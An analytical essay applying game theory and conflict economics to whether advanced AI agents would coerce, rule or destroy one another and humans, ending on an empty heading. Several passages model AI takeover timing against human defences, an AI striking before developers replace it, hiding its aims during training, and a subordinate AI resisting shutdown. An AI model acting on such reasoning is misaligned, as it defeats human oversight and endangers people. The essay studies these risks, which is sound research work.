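# Would advanced AI agents influence, control or destroy one another?

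## What can one agent do to a rival, and why is fighting a puzzle?

Research on conflict between advanced AI agents draws on AI safety and game theory, the mathematical study of choices whose results depend on what others choose. It concerns two highly capable agents that want things they cannot both have. In this literature, an agent is anything that chooses actions to reach goals, but here the term mainly means an AI system that can plan and model others. Two such systems might quarrel over computing power, legal settlements, payment for AI systems' labour, or the rules of conduct for a successor they train jointly, according to the 2026 post *A high-level model of AI bargaining*.

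Economists and political scientists developed most of the theory to explain wars between states, and researchers on AI risk later borrowed it. It implies that two rational agents that understand their situation should almost never fight, because some settlement would leave both better off than fighting. Anyone who predicts that advanced AIs would destroy one another therefore has to explain what would keep them from settling. Some obstacles are already known, and people who think AIs would be too clever to fight have to explain why these would not stop AIs as they stop states.

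### The options

Suppose agents A and B both want the same data centres. Each can try any of the following on the other.

| Option | What A does | What remains afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| Destruction | Permanently ends B's ability to act | Nothing of B, and whatever part of the data centres survived |
| Disabling | Removes B's ability to act for a time or in one domain, in a way that someone can undo | B's goals and knowledge, and the chance of its return |
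| Coercion | Changes B's choice by threatening or imposing costs | B with its goals intact, less any damage A has done |
| Deception | Changes B's choice by causing it to believe something false | B intact, acting on the false belief until it finds out |
| Persuasion | Changes B's choice with honest argument or information | B intact, with different beliefs |
| Control | Gains lasting power over what B does or produces, by ruling it, capturing it or altering its goals | B's abilities, now at A's disposal |
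| Bargain | Agrees with B on a division | Both agents, each with a share |

Coercion, deception and persuasion are forms of influence, in which A changes what B chooses but B still makes the choice. Control goes further, because A's power over B lasts. The distinctions are not sharp. A threat that A can renew every day is close to control, and disabling B for a thousand years is almost the same as destroying it. Still, only destruction is irreversible, since A can switch a disabled B back on but cannot restore it after wiping the last copy. A bargain can also depend on one of the other options, since B may agree only because A has threatened it.

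### Brute force and the power to hurt

*The Diplomacy of Violence*, the opening chapter of the economist Schelling's *Arms and Influence* (1966), distinguishes brute force from the power to hurt. An agent uses brute force to take what it wants or hold what it has, and uses the power to hurt to make someone else hand the thing over. To succeed by brute force, an agent has to overcome its opponent's strength but can ignore its wishes, which is why force works against weeds and floods as well as against armies. Hurting a victim gains nothing directly, so its only use, apart from sport and revenge, is to change what the victim does.

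Brute force and the power to hurt also behave differently in a contest. Opposing strengths cancel out, so two sides cannot both overpower each other, but they can both hurt each other badly. Brute force succeeds when an agent uses it, whereas the power to hurt works best when held in reserve. Brute force also gets only what needs no cooperation. In Schelling's example from unarmed combat, a blow can disable a man, but walking him to jail takes a hold that hurts when he resists and eases when he goes along. In the data centre case, A might wipe B's machines by force, but force alone would not get B to explain how its software works.

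Coercion requires more conditions than brute force does. The victim must have something to lose, understand what the other side wants, and believe that complying will bring relief. Schelling notes that a victim facing certain death has no choice to make, and that threatening a collision does nothing against an unmanned vehicle. Some AI systems may likewise place no value on their own survival. Such a system will not yield to a threat of deletion, although a rival could still threaten something it does value, such as the completion of its project.

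The same act can be brute force or coercion, depending on its purpose. Schelling writes that American troops used brute force when they hunted down Comanches to exterminate them, and coercion when they raided villages to make the survivors behave. He finds both policies in Genghis Khan's career. At first the Khan followed a Mongol creed that the vanquished can never be friends and must die for the victor's safety. Later he turned to coercion, driving captives ahead of his army so that any defender who resisted would kill his own people first.

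Influence of this kind depends on the ability to destroy. In Schelling's historical cases, an army usually had to win before it could coerce anyone. The Persian commander under whom Xenophon fought dispersed the enemy's soldiers and burned their villages, then sent prisoners into the hills to tell the remaining tribes to come down and submit. With nuclear weapons, a state can devastate an enemy without first beating its army, and Schelling concluded that wars and threats of war had become "techniques of influence, not of destruction". In a 2008 preface, which *This taboo is an asset to be treasured* reprints in part, he applied this idea to terrorists. He reasoned that anyone able to assemble a nuclear device must be highly intelligent, and he hoped such people would see that the weapon is more useful for influence than for simple destruction. This is an early version of the argument that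 capable agents will prefer influence, and it assumes that they want something from those they could destroy.

"Influence or destroy" is therefore a misleading way to put the choice, because an agent can coerce a rival only if it has some means of harming it. Without one, it must rely on deception, persuasion or trade. An agent may also build the means to destroy a rival without ever intending to use them, and the rival may be unable to tell what it intends.

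### Payoffs, equilibrium and mixed motives

In game theory, a payoff is a number that measures how much an agent values an outcome by its own standards. An agent maximises expected utility when it picks the action with the highest average payoff, weighted by the probability of each possible result. A Nash equilibrium is a set of choices, one for each agent, where no agent can gain by changing only its own choice.

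In a game of pure opposition, one side's gain is always the other's loss, so the two have nothing to bargain over. *The Reasons for Wars* (Jackson and Morelli, 2009) gives the example of a leader who wants to eradicate the followers of another religion, and whom perhaps no agreement would satisfy. Most disputes involve mixed motives, meaning that the agents want different outcomes but dislike some of the same ones. For example, two agents that want the same data centres have mixed motives if a fight would damage the buildings.

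*Cooperation, Conflict, and Transformative Artificial Intelligence* (Clifton, 2020), a research agenda from the Center on Long-Term Risk, sets out three standard games of this sort. In each game, both agents choose to cooperate or defect without knowing what the other will do.

| Game | Both cooperate | One cooperates, one defects | Both defect | Equilibria |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prisoner's Dilemma | −1 each | Cooperator −3, defector 0 | −2 each | Both defect |
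| Chicken | 0 each | Cooperator −1, defector 1 | −10 each | One cooperates while the other defects, or both choose at random |
| Stag Hunt | 3 each | Cooperator 0, defector 2 | 1 each | Both cooperate, or both defect |

Political scientists often read the Prisoner's Dilemma as an arms race. Whatever B does, A does better by arming (0 instead of −1 if B disarms, and −2 instead of −3 if B arms). The same is true for B, so both arm and get −2, when disarming together would have given them −1. In the Stag Hunt, both can get the best outcome if each trusts the other to go for it. In Chicken, two drivers head straight at each other. In the equilibrium where both choose at random, each drives on one time in ten, so they crash one time in a hundred. An equilibrium is stable, but it can leave everyone worse off than they need to be, and it can include some chance of disaster.

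### The bargaining range

In *Rationalist Explanations for War*, the political scientist Fearon (1995) put the puzzle about fighting in its modern form by asking why two sides go to war when both know in advance that they will lose something by it. They could agree now on whatever division of the spoils they expect at the end, and keep what the war would have consumed.

His model treats a fight as a lottery in which one side wins everything with some probability and both sides suffer losses. Suppose the prize is worth 100, A wins with probability 0.6, and fighting makes A lose 10 and B lose 15. Fighting is then worth 0.6 × 100 − 10 = 50 to A and 0.4 × 100 − 15 = 25 to B. Those values add up to 75, so the fight destroys 25. Both sides would do better than fighting under any division that gives A more than 50 but less than 75 and B the rest, and this interval is the bargaining range.

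In general, if the prize is worth 1, A wins with probability p, and the costs of fighting are cA and cB, then the shares for A that both sides prefer to fighting run from p − cA to p + cB, a range as wide as the two costs combined. If the agents are neutral or averse to risk and can divide the prize, this range exists whenever fighting has a cost. In Fearon's example, two parties have even odds in a war over $100, and fighting costs each of them $20. War is then worth $30 to each, so both do better with any split that gives each more than $30.

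The arithmetic rules out some popular explanations of war. One is that wars happen when both sides expect to gain more than they lose. In the worked example, A and B would both gain from fighting, but both would do better with an agreement. Another explanation is anarchy, the absence of any authority that could stop an attack. Fearon grants that anarchy leaves states free to fight, but asks how it would keep them from an agreement that both prefer.

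One side's dissatisfaction with the current division is not enough to explain fighting either. Suppose A holds only 30 of the 100 and fighting is worth 50 to A. A would rather fight than keep 30, but B can raise A's share to 50 and keep the other 50, which is twice what B would get from fighting. Powell (2006), in *War as a Commitment Problem*, makes the general point that when B offers A exactly what fighting is worth to A, B keeps everything saved by avoiding the fight. With full information and a positive cost of fighting, B therefore prefers to concede, however large the concession.

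A peaceful settlement can still be bad for the weaker side. If A's chance of winning rises to 0.95 and the costs stay the same, fighting is worth 85 to A and −10 to B. B would then rather hand over the entire prize than fight, so the settlement the model predicts may be surrender.

In the formula, p represents what Schelling called brute force, and cB represents the power to hurt. If A becomes more likely to win, both ends of the range move in its favour. If A acquires a weapon that doubles the damage B would suffer, from 15 to 30, without improving A's odds of winning the data centres, the upper end of the range rises from 75 to 90, and A may be able to extract up to 15 more.

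### Why rational agents might still fight

Fearon found three reasons rational agents could fail to reach a deal within the bargaining range: private information, trouble with commitment, and stakes that cannot be divided. He thought the last was by far the weakest. Clifton, Martin and DiGiovanni (2022), in *When does technical work to reduce AGI conflict make a difference?*, studied the question for artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI with broadly human capabilities or better. *When would AGIs engage in conflict?*, a part of their series written by Clifton, extends Fearon's list. It defines costly conflict as any outcome to which all the agents involved prefer some other outcome, and examines how agents that maximise expected utility could end up there. Including cases where conflict is not costly by an agent's own standards, there are five causes.

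1. Private information: one side knows something about its own strength or resolve that the other does not, and has reason not to reveal it. If A might be a strong type that wins three quarters of its fights or a weak type that wins one quarter, an offer that satisfies the strong type overpays the weak one, and B may gamble on a low offer.
2. Inability to commit: no one has reason to believe that a promise of peace will hold. A country may attack a neighbour that is growing stronger, because the neighbour cannot bind itself not to exploit its strength later, a situation that Baliga and Sjostrom call the Thucydides trap.
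3. Indivisible stakes: the prize comes whole or not at all. Two countries claim one holy site, and half of it is worth nothing to either.
4. Miscoordination: a peaceful outcome is available, but the agents misjudge each other on the way to it. One locks in a demand for 50% of a resource while the other locks in a demand for 70%, each expecting the other to give way.
5. Preferences for conflict: an agent values the fight, or the rival's suffering, for its own sake. A spiteful agent subtracts its rival's losses from its own costs, so the range of settlements it would accept shrinks.

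It is doubtful that indivisible stakes belong on this list. Fearon observed that parties can usually add side-payments, take turns or draw lots, and that Mafia families have shared out construction contracts by lottery. Clifton's 2020 agenda gives a version for AI. If both sides trust a simulator in which A wins 60% of the runs, they can run it once and give the whole prize to the winner. With the numbers above, this draw is worth 60 to A and 40 to B, compared with 50 and 25 for a real fight. But after the draw, the loser has no reason to hand anything over. Powell concludes that indivisible stakes are really a commitment problem, which seems right because the agents lack a way to make the draw binding.

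Clifton claims that the full list is exhaustive, "except for a few implausible edge cases", and supports the claim with an informal argument. Kalai and colleagues showed in 2010 what is possible when agents know each other's strength and payoffs, can make conditional commitments (I disarm if you have bound yourself to disarm) and can settle matters by a shared random draw. Any efficient outcome that gives each agent more than it could secure alone is then reached by some equilibrium. So if agents with this knowledge face a game in which every equilibrium is wasteful, they must lack either the commitments or the draw. When agents have private information, that can also rule out a peaceful equilibrium, but only if something stops them from disclosing it. In the remaining games, a peaceful equilibrium exists but the agents miss it. They may settle into a worse equilibrium, as when both defect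 in the Stag Hunt, or reach no equilibrium at all, as when each driver in Chicken is confident that the other will swerve. One edge case is an agent that refuses to cooperate because it suspects its rival of punishing cooperators.

This holds up well within its definitions, but Jackson and Morelli show where those definitions are too narrow. They list Fearon's three causes and add two more. The first is agency problems, in which the leader who decides on war may collect the gains while others suffer the losses. Clifton's agents are single minds that bear their own losses, so the problem cannot arise among them, but it could easily arise for an AI negotiator whose training rewarded winning and whose owner pays for the damage. The second is that coalitions can block agreements. Suppose three agents divide 100 by majority vote. A and B agree on 50 each, which leaves C with nothing. C then offers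 A 60 and keeps 40, B offers C an even split, and the offers continue without end. Clifton's argument relies on Nash equilibrium, which only rules out gains from one agent deviating alone, so it gives no assurance against groups that deviate together.

Another possible explanation, from Powell, is that peace may require each side to pay for defences forever. In the worked example, if the two sides' combined arms spending exceeds 25 over the long run, too little of the prize remains to give A its 50 and B its 25, and a fight that removes the threat for good looks better to at least one of them. This can be classed as an inability to commit, since both agents would gain from disarming if each could trust the other to stay disarmed. But Powell warned that "commitment problem" can become a catch-all label, useful only if it refers to the same mechanism in different cases. The list of explanations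 is nearly complete partly because this category is so broad.

Different causes lead to different kinds of fight, which affects whether an agent influences its rival or destroys it. Jackson and Morelli point out that when private information causes a fight, the fighting reveals who is strong, and agents that can make binding agreements may then settle early. If no agreement would be binding, the fight can go on until one side wins or the losses become overwhelming. Powell adds that learning more about a rival does not always make peace more likely. Britain went to war because it had grown surer through 1939 of what Hitler wanted.

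Neither list covers how often each cause would occur among AIs. Goldstein (2025), in *Will AI and Humanity Go to War?*, argues that failures of information and commitment are especially likely between AIs and humans because AI capabilities are hard to measure and may increase suddenly, AI systems are hard to interpret, and the two sides analyse information differently. Much of this would also apply between two AIs, though how differently they analyse information could depend on how similar their designs are. Clifton sees some grounds for optimism because AIs may have ways to inspect and bind one another that states lack, but thinks that early systems might be able to start a destructive conflict before they have these safeguards.

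### What the model assumes

Fearon's result depends on each agent being unitary, with one set of preferences and one decision-maker. He wrote in a footnote that "rational unitary-actor explanations" would have been the more accurate label for his subject. Jackson and Morelli treat the Israeli-Palestinian conflict as a case where each apparent party is made up of factions, and one faction can reject a deal that suits another. An AI system that runs as thousands of copies with different instructions and owners may or may not be one agent in Fearon's sense.

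The model also requires divisible stakes and agents that do not seek risk. An AI could break both conditions at once if its goal has a threshold. Suppose A needs at least 80 of the 100 units for its project and anything less is useless to it. Every division in the original range, from 50 to 75, is now worthless to A, while a fight still gives it a 60% chance of success. B would rather fight, which is worth 25 to it, than concede 80 and keep 20, so no division works. Both would still do better than by fighting if they held a lottery that gave A everything with a probability between 0.6 and 0.75, but this depends entirely on the loser keeping its word. The existence of such a lottery agrees with Powell's finding that a bargaining range exists even for indivisible stakes and for agents that seek risk, as long as fighting is costly.

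Treating a fight as a costly lottery also assumes that there is one true probability that A would win, and that it doesn't depend on who attacks first. The agents may estimate this probability differently. If A puts its own chance at 0.6 and B puts its own at 0.7, A demands at least 50 and B at least 55, and no division of 100 can satisfy both. Fearon held that fully rational agents with the same information would reach the same estimate, so any such gap must come from private information. He conceded that agents with limited powers of reasoning might also disagree because the world is complicated. Clifton's agenda allows that AI systems may run on a messy set of trained heuristics that no utility function captures well, and *A high-level model of AI bargaining* does not assume that agents maximise expected utility or reach an equilibrium. For such agents, the five causes are a starting list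 that should also include plain error.

The assumed losses from fighting are as questionable as the assumed probabilities. If attacking meant a loss of only 1 for each side, the range in the worked example would run only from 59 to 61. A settlement would still exist, but the two sides could miss it if either one's estimate were off by a few points. The prediction of peace therefore depends heavily on how much an advanced AI would lose by attacking, which might be little if it kept copies of itself elsewhere and risked no lives of its own.

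In Fearon's model, the value of the prize doesn't depend on what happens to the loser. If A wins, it collects 100 whether B is destroyed or keeps working under A's direction.

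## When is a rival worth more under control than destroyed?

A defeated rival can be a source of income. If agent A defeats agent B, which designs chips or writes software, A might collect B's output for years, but only if A leaves B able to work. Economists have studied this choice in bandits and autocrats, who decide how much to take from people too weak to stop them.

### The stationary bandit

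Olson (1993), in *Dictatorship, Democracy, and Development*, asked why people in 1920s China would prefer a warlord who robbed them continually to bandits who robbed them and left. The warlord Feng Yu-hsiang was known for using his army to suppress bandits, and most people in his territory apparently liked him better than the bandits. Olson argues that robbers who move on have little reason to care what a place will produce next year. A robber who settles down and keeps other robbers out has a reason to care, because he will rob the same people again. He takes only part of what they produce, so that they keep producing, and forbids anyone to kill or maim them. Olson calls him a stationary bandit, and calls his stake in his subjects' output an encompassing interest.

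Self-interest alone can lead A to limit how much it takes from B. Suppose B would produce 100 units a year if A took nothing, and one unit less for every percentage point of tax. A tax of 80% then brings in 0.8 × 20 = 16, while a tax of 50% brings in 0.5 × 50 = 25. That is the most A can get, so A has no reason to lower the tax further. At that rate A also receives half of any increase in B's output, so A gains by spending on B's power supply or protection until the last unit spent adds only two units of output. Olson compares such a ruler to a rancher who waters and guards his cattle.

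*The Economics of Autocracy and Majority Rule* (McGuire and Olson 1998, first published as an article in 1996) adds that the bandit does best by making clear in advance how much he will take, so that his subjects know what they can keep. But as Olson had already pointed out, nobody can enforce an autocrat's promise, because a ruler whom a court could overrule would not be an autocrat. His subjects therefore invest less than they would if they trusted his promise, and he collects less.

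Settling down to rule others requires a long time horizon and a surplus to take from them. A ruler who cares only about the coming year gains by seizing any asset worth more than the taxes it would yield that year, and at the extreme he behaves like a roving bandit. Olson thought there were almost countless examples of kings and dictators who confiscated property, repudiated loans or debased the coinage. He also observed that hunter-gatherers had little or no reason to keep slaves, because captives could not produce enough beyond their own subsistence to make guarding them worthwhile.

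The argument so far treats the ruler as roughly a profit-maximiser. According to *Are stationary bandits better?* (2006), a post on the economics blog Marginal Revolution, real stationary bandits such as Stalin and Mao were not. Olson thought that autocrats harmed their societies most through their appetite for military power, prestige and territory. An AI might pursue its goal more consistently than Stalin did, but if that goal requires removing B, the AI will remove B even if it could keep taxing it.

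### A superintelligence that could take everything

In *Some Economics of Artificial Superintelligence*, first circulated in 2025, Thompson (2026) applies Olson's reasoning to an AI far more capable than any human. He assumes that the AI gives no weight to human welfare. It wants to make paperclips, say, and needs zinc that humans own. Thompson then weakens humanity's position step by step, asking each time whether the AI would take everything.

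In his starting case, the AI can buy the zinc or steal it, and humans can still punish theft by retaking the zinc and cutting the AI's electricity or computing power. The threat works only if humans would lose less by punishing the theft than by accepting it. If they would lose 50 by accepting it and 30 by punishing it, they will punish, and the AI, expecting this, buys the zinc. If they would instead lose 70 by punishing it, they will let the theft go, so the AI steals.

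Next, Thompson makes the AI too strong to punish but surrounds it with equally strong AIs. If the local AI takes everything, people move part of their production to a neighbour that takes less, and they never come back. The AI can therefore steal everything, which earns it a large payoff S once and a small payoff s in each later period, or it can skim, which earns a moderate payoff T in every period. The choice depends on its discount factor δ, which is the value it places now on one unit received a period later. Skimming is at least as good when

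δ ≥ (S − T) / (S − s).

With S = 100, T = 60 and s = 20, the AI skims if δ is at least 40/80 = 0.5. It never buys the zinc, because both kinds of theft earn more than trade.

In the third step, people have nowhere to go, either because one AI dominates or because the AIs collude. The same inequality applies, but for Olson's reason, which is that people who have lost everything produce little. A patient AI would tax them, and might commit to a fixed tax schedule so that they produce more. Thompson expects a superintelligence to be patient because it has no natural lifespan and can keep backups.

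In the last step, the AI has only one opportunity to take from humans, which removes its stake in the future. Thompson adapts this step from Peter Leeson's model of banditry in precolonial west central Africa. Humans move first and produce only what they need to live on, which leaves almost nothing to steal. The AI can ignore them, which is worth 30 to it in this illustration, or pay in advance for zinc, which is worth 50 when humans deliver it later. The AI pays if its discount factor is at least 30/50 = 0.6. Humans deliver the zinc because the AI would otherwise take what little they have.

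Thompson concludes that the worst outcome occurs only if humans cannot impose credible sanctions, humans cannot leave, and the AI is short-sighted. If any of these conditions fails, the AI does better by leaving people with something.

The credit step seems the weakest of the four because it assumes that the AI can seize goods but cannot force anyone to make them. An agent with what Schelling calls the power to hurt could make people suffer until they produced. Thompson accepts that an AI might enslave humans and argues that its interest in their output would still protect them from gratuitous cruelty, but that is much less reassuring than being paid in advance.

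### Rule or destroy: a calculation

The same inequality applies to the choice between ruling a rival and destroying it. Suppose A has beaten B. Destroying B yields 300 once, in machines and freed resources. Ruling B yields 40 per period, starting now, after subtracting the resources used to police it. In Thompson's terms, S is 300, T is 40 and s is 0, so ruling is worth more when A's discount factor exceeds 260/300, or about 0.87. At a discount factor of 0.95, ruling forever is worth 40/(1 − 0.95) = 800.

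This leaves out revolts. Suppose B has a 10% chance of breaking free in each period, after which A collects nothing. A then values each period's income at 0.95 × 0.9 = 0.855 of the previous period's, and controlling B is worth only 40/(1 − 0.855), or about 276.

| Discount factor | Chance of revolt per period | Value of ruling | Value of destroying | Better choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.80 | None | 200 | 300 | Destroy |
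| 0.95 | None | 800 | 300 | Rule |
| 0.95 | 5% | 410 | 300 | Rule |
| 0.95 | 10% | 276 | 300 | Destroy |

At a discount factor of 0.95, destroying the rival becomes the better choice when the chance of revolt reaches about 8.8%. If a revolt also did 100 worth of damage to A, the value of ruling in the last row would fall from 276 to about 210.

A also faces this choice again in every period. With a 10% chance of revolt, A loses 0.145 × 300 = 43.5 on average by putting off B's destruction for one period, which is more than the 40 it receives in tribute. Even if B has delivered its tribute faithfully for years, A may still destroy it after learning that B has found an ally.

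However, destruction is irreversible, so A may gain by waiting. Suppose A sees an even chance that better monitoring will cut the risk of revolt from 10% to 2% after one period, which would make ruling B worth about 580. If A waits a period to find out, and destroys B if the monitoring does not improve, the expected value is 40 + 0.855 × (0.5 × 580 + 0.5 × 300), or about 416. That is more than the 300 from destroying B at once, even though ruling B is worth less than destroying it if the monitoring never improves.

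The calculation also casts doubt on Thompson's claim that an AI would be patient because it does not age. A's discount factor depends on what it could do with the money as well as on how long it will last. If A can invest the 300 at a return of 20% per period, a unit next period is worth 1/1.2 = 0.83 now, and A destroys B even with no risk of revolt. Fast growth, which many people expect from advanced AI, would therefore make even an agent that does not age act impatiently. An AI that expects its developers to replace it within a year would also be impatient, because its horizon is short, like that of Olson's insecure autocrat.

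### When the ruler can do without its subjects

Thompson's result holds only if T is larger than s, that is, if a subject who keeps something yields more per period than whatever remains after A has taken everything. Suppose A can replace B with machines that bring in 45 per period. Destroying B then yields 300 at once and 45 in every later period, while ruling B yields 40 per period, so destruction is better for A however patient A is. Thompson's payoffs thus include a fourth condition, that the weaker side must produce something the stronger side cannot get more easily without it.

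Thompson defends this assumption with comparative advantage, the principle that two parties can gain from trade even if one of them is better at everything. A superintelligence might mine zinc better than humans do, but its processing power could be worth more in interstellar engineering, so it would leave the mining to them. This shows that human labour could be useful, but not that it would be worth the resources needed to sustain humans. Horses could pull ploughs as well as before when tractors arrived, but most farms stopped keeping them. If B uses energy each period that A could turn into output worth 60, and gives A only 40 in return, A loses 20 a period by keeping B.

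Thompson also considers an AI that needs nothing from humans but harms them as a side effect, for example through pollution. He suggests that humans might offer it something to stop, provided that both sides can easily define and enforce the terms. But such an AI may have no use for anything humans could offer, and no court could make it keep the agreement.

*Strategic Mass Killings* (Esteban, Morelli and Rohner, 2015) presents an economic model of the decision to kill. The model predicts that mass killings are most likely where owning natural resources brings in a large income, society is polarised, institutions constrain how groups share that income, and labour is unproductive. The paper's data on countries and ethnic groups confirmed the role of oil, gas and diamonds, and of the other main factors.

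For example, suppose A holds a mine that would yield 100 a period to any holder, and the rules entitle B's group to 30. If B's work adds 20 to total income, A receives 100 + 20 − 30 = 90 while B lives and 100 if B is gone. If B's work adds 50, A receives 120 while B lives and would lose 20 by killing B. Data centres and power plants are more like the mine than Olson's farmland, since much of their output does not depend on the loser's effort. The rule that protects B's share can also give A a motive to remove B, and a scheme that guarantees every AI system a fixed share of computing power could create the same motive. The evidence comes from civil conflicts among humans, in which hatred and fear also played a part, so it supports the prediction for AIs only by analogy.

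In an earlier version of the paper, Esteban, Morelli and Rohner (2010) also found a reason not to exterminate rivals, which is that groups fight harder when defeat could mean massacre. In polarised societies, either both sides are ready to kill the losers or neither is. In less polarised ones, sometimes only the larger group is, and the smaller group compensates by fighting harder from the start. An agent known for destroying whoever it defeats will therefore meet stronger resistance and gain less from each victory. If B's resistance ruins 50 of the 300 that A hoped to gain, destroying B yields 250. Ruling B is then the better choice again, because it yields 276 even with a 10% chance of revolt.

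### Capable subordinates

B's tribute and B's chance of revolt are separate numbers in the calculation, but both probably rise with B's ability. Each period, a weak captive might pay 40 and have a 2% chance of revolting, while a strong one might pay 60 and have a 20% chance. At a discount factor of 0.95, ruling the weak captive is worth about 580 and ruling the strong one only 250. A might therefore keep the weak captive and destroy the strong one, even though the strong one pays 50% more per period.

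Gans (2017), in *Self-Regulating Artificial General Intelligence*, found a similar problem for an AI that builds its own subordinates. He uses an economic model called the jungle, in which any agent can take everything from weaker agents without loss to itself. A paperclip-making AI wants more power to get more metal. Gans assumes it can improve only by switching on a separate AI with a specialised goal. An AI that specialises in gathering power would become stronger than the paperclip maker and take its resources too. The paperclip maker foresees this and never switches on such an AI. It does switch on research AIs, because they gather no power and cannot take its resources.

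Gans says a master has a control problem when a subordinate has different interests, is stronger than the master, and wants more resources than the master and everyone weaker have combined. Humans who build AIs may face this problem, and he argues that an AI would face it in turn.

Gans considers two ways the paperclip maker might avoid this problem. It could design its subordinate to hand over what it gathers and then stop. Gans doubts that this would work, because the subordinate could never be certain that its job was finished. Since a shutdown might be irreversible, it would have reason to keep running and gathering power. Alternatively, the AI could improve itself without creating a separate agent and keep its original goal as it does so. Gans leaves open whether an AI could do this, but his result fails if it can. It also fails if an AI can solve the control problem with perfect confidence,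 as *AI and the paperclip problem*, VoxEU's plain-language account of the argument, acknowledges.

A captured rival is in some ways a worse subordinate than one that A builds, because someone else chose its goals. Gans's distinction between research and power suggests a compromise, in which A keeps B as a chip designer but takes away its access to weapons, money and networks. By his definition, B poses no control problem if it is weaker than A. But his jungle model rules out coalitions. Ten captives might together overpower A even if it could beat any one of them, and a free rival might offer to help them. If A uses other AIs as guards, it has to control them too. Thompson avoids this difficulty by assuming a superintelligence strong enough to control any agents under it.

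### When the captive is software

Thompson's weaker party is humanity, and two AIs differ from his example in ways that change the result. An AI's abilities lie largely in its weights, the numbers it acquires in training that determine how it responds. If A seizes B's weights, it can shut down every running copy of B, take over the machines and keep the file of weights. A then has the 300 and can also restart B whenever B's skills are worth the trouble, an option no human conqueror has had. Keeping the file this way amounts to disabling B, and the only extra benefit of deleting it is that nobody can steal it and bring B back.

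B's file might be worth keeping even if B produces nothing, because A can use it to study B. A can run a copy in isolation, put it through thousands of invented situations and reset it after each one. This could reveal what B knows, how it plans and what settlement it would accept, which is useful if other copies of B are still outside A's control.

A could also retrain B to share its goals. If this worked, A would have almost no need to police B and almost no risk of revolt, so controlling B would be better for A than destroying it in most of the cases above. But A would need to know that the retraining had worked. Thompson, summarising research on AI safety, notes that developers cannot yet reliably detect when and why even simple systems pursue certain subgoals, and that an advanced AI would have strong reasons to hide its real aims during training. A superintelligent A might have far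 better tools for detecting this, but B might also be far more skilful at hiding its aims.

Retraining would also remove the ruler's reason to limit how much it takes. Olson's ruler leaves people half of their output because they would otherwise stop working. An AI that its captor has trained to work for nothing needs only electricity and maintenance, so the captor can take the rest. The captor therefore has more reason than a human autocrat to keep its rival running.

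Of Thompson's protections, sanctions carry over best to AIs. An AI victim, or other AIs that dislike theft, can cut off a thief whenever they would lose less by doing so than they lose from the theft. Software can move much faster than people can, but the threat to leave is less useful than that suggests, because B leaves its machines behind, whereas a human who leaves takes their labour with them. If A wanted the machines, it loses nothing when B leaves. B may also leave a copy of itself behind unless it manages to delete the original.

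Trade on credit depends on nobody being able to steal goods that do not exist yet. But if A holds B's weights, it already has the means to produce B's future work. B can still bargain if it keeps its weights out of A's reach, or if it can refuse to work in a way that resetting and retraining cannot overcome. A weak AI might also gain nothing from trading with a much stronger one. *Artificial Superintelligence May be Useless* (2026) models the flow of money among humans and AI agents and finds that in any equilibrium the more powerful agents bring no economic benefit to the less capable ones. If that held for A and B, B would have no economic reason to cooperate, and A would have to rely on force. The paper's results depend on which agents buy from which, though, and actual AI economies may have a different structure.

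Comparative advantage is a weaker reason to keep a rival AI than to keep human workers, because a chip that runs B can run A instead, while a human miner cannot turn into a superintelligent engineer. If A collects 40 per period from B, but a copy of A would earn 55 on the same machines, A loses 15 per period by keeping B running. B is worth running only if it does something that A cannot do as well on the same chips, and A can study B's weights to learn how to do it. This is probably the strongest reason to expect one AI to replace another instead of ruling it, though A could still store B's weights.

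Hardware favours control instead when A cannot remove B without damaging the machines. Deleting B's software leaves them intact, so A gets the full 300. If A can defeat B only by bombing data centres and wrecking power lines, and this ruins 60% of the machines, destruction yields 120. Controlling B, which yields 276, is then far better, provided that A can take control without a similar battle. Whether A prefers destruction may therefore depend on details such as whether it has B's passwords.

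### The argument from nature

A more optimistic argument draws on biology. Powerful species live alongside weaker ones, and in most cases they neither subjugate nor eradicate them. Some of these relationships are mutually useful. Ethiopian wolves walk among gelada monkeys without eating their young, apparently because the monkeys' presence helps them catch rodents. In other cases, one species avoids the other, as swimmers avoid jellyfish, or ignores it, as humans mostly ignore plankton. On this view, greater ability need not change the pattern, because it makes cooperation and avoidance easier as well as killing. Humans might well hire ants to inspect narrow pipes if the two could communicate, and AIs could communicate easily, so greater ability may even favour cooperation.

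The claim about ability is weaker than it sounds. Becoming more capable may make all of A's options easier, but not necessarily equally so, and A will choose whichever serves it best. Indifference offers little safety either, since people who clear rainforest harm the species that live there while seldom having anything against them. Examples from nature are also a biased sample, because the species alive today are the ones their neighbours did not wipe out.

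Two AIs may have more in common than most pairs of species do, because they might want the same chips and electricity, whereas humans and jellyfish want different things and live in different places. People can also leave jellyfish alone because jellyfish will be no more dangerous in ten years than they are now, but a rival AI might be. Bees are a better comparison, since humans protect them for pollination, but that protection lasts only until someone has a cheaper way to pollinate crops.

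## When does it pay to strike first or eliminate a rival?

The main argument for destroying a rival early is that a rival that would lose a fight today may be able to win one next year. This applies even to a rival that pays tribute and has no plans to attack.

### The case for elimination

People who expect advanced AIs to fight until only one remains usually assume that the AIs' goals have no upper limit. Suppose one AI, A, wants to turn all the matter it can reach into paperclips, and another, B, wants to turn it into pencils. Every tonne that B uses is a tonne that A cannot have, so each would do better if the other were gone. The same is true if both make paperclips but each values only paperclips of its own design. A's most urgent rival may even be its own next version. If A's developers plan to replace it with a version whose goals differ slightly, A has to act before it is replaced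 or give up on its goals.

On this view, waiting is dangerous because developers keep releasing new AIs. Suppose an AI, A, has a 1% chance of overcoming human defences today, and this chance doubles every year. If A succeeds, it must still fight the other AIs, and every AI is equally likely to win. If A starts alone and the number of AIs grows by half each year, A's overall chance rises from 1% to almost 6% in year seven, when A is sure to overcome the humans, and then falls, so A should attack in year seven. If instead A's chance of overcoming human defences grows by half each year and the number of AIs doubles, A's overall chance only falls, so its best option is to attack at once, with a 1% chance of success. If most AIs were in this second position, people would see many failed attacks before one succeeded.

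A. Nobody, a writer on the Effective Altruism Forum, expects a war between AIs to be silent. The attacker would secretly map its rival's servers and backups, then take them all down within seconds, and researchers would see only an advanced system that had failed for no clear reason. The essay accepts that most AIs might prefer to cooperate, but argues that a single AI built to hunt others would force the rest to strike first, because none could be sure which AI would attack next.

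Neither argument rules out the AIs dividing the matter between them. As Fearon showed, two sides with opposed goals still gain from a settlement if fighting would use up or destroy resources, so the paperclip maker and the pencil maker need a further reason to fight. The hunter doesn't give them one either, because the other AIs have reason to unite against it as well as to fear one another. The case for eliminating a rival is much stronger when a settlement would not last.

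### Preventive war

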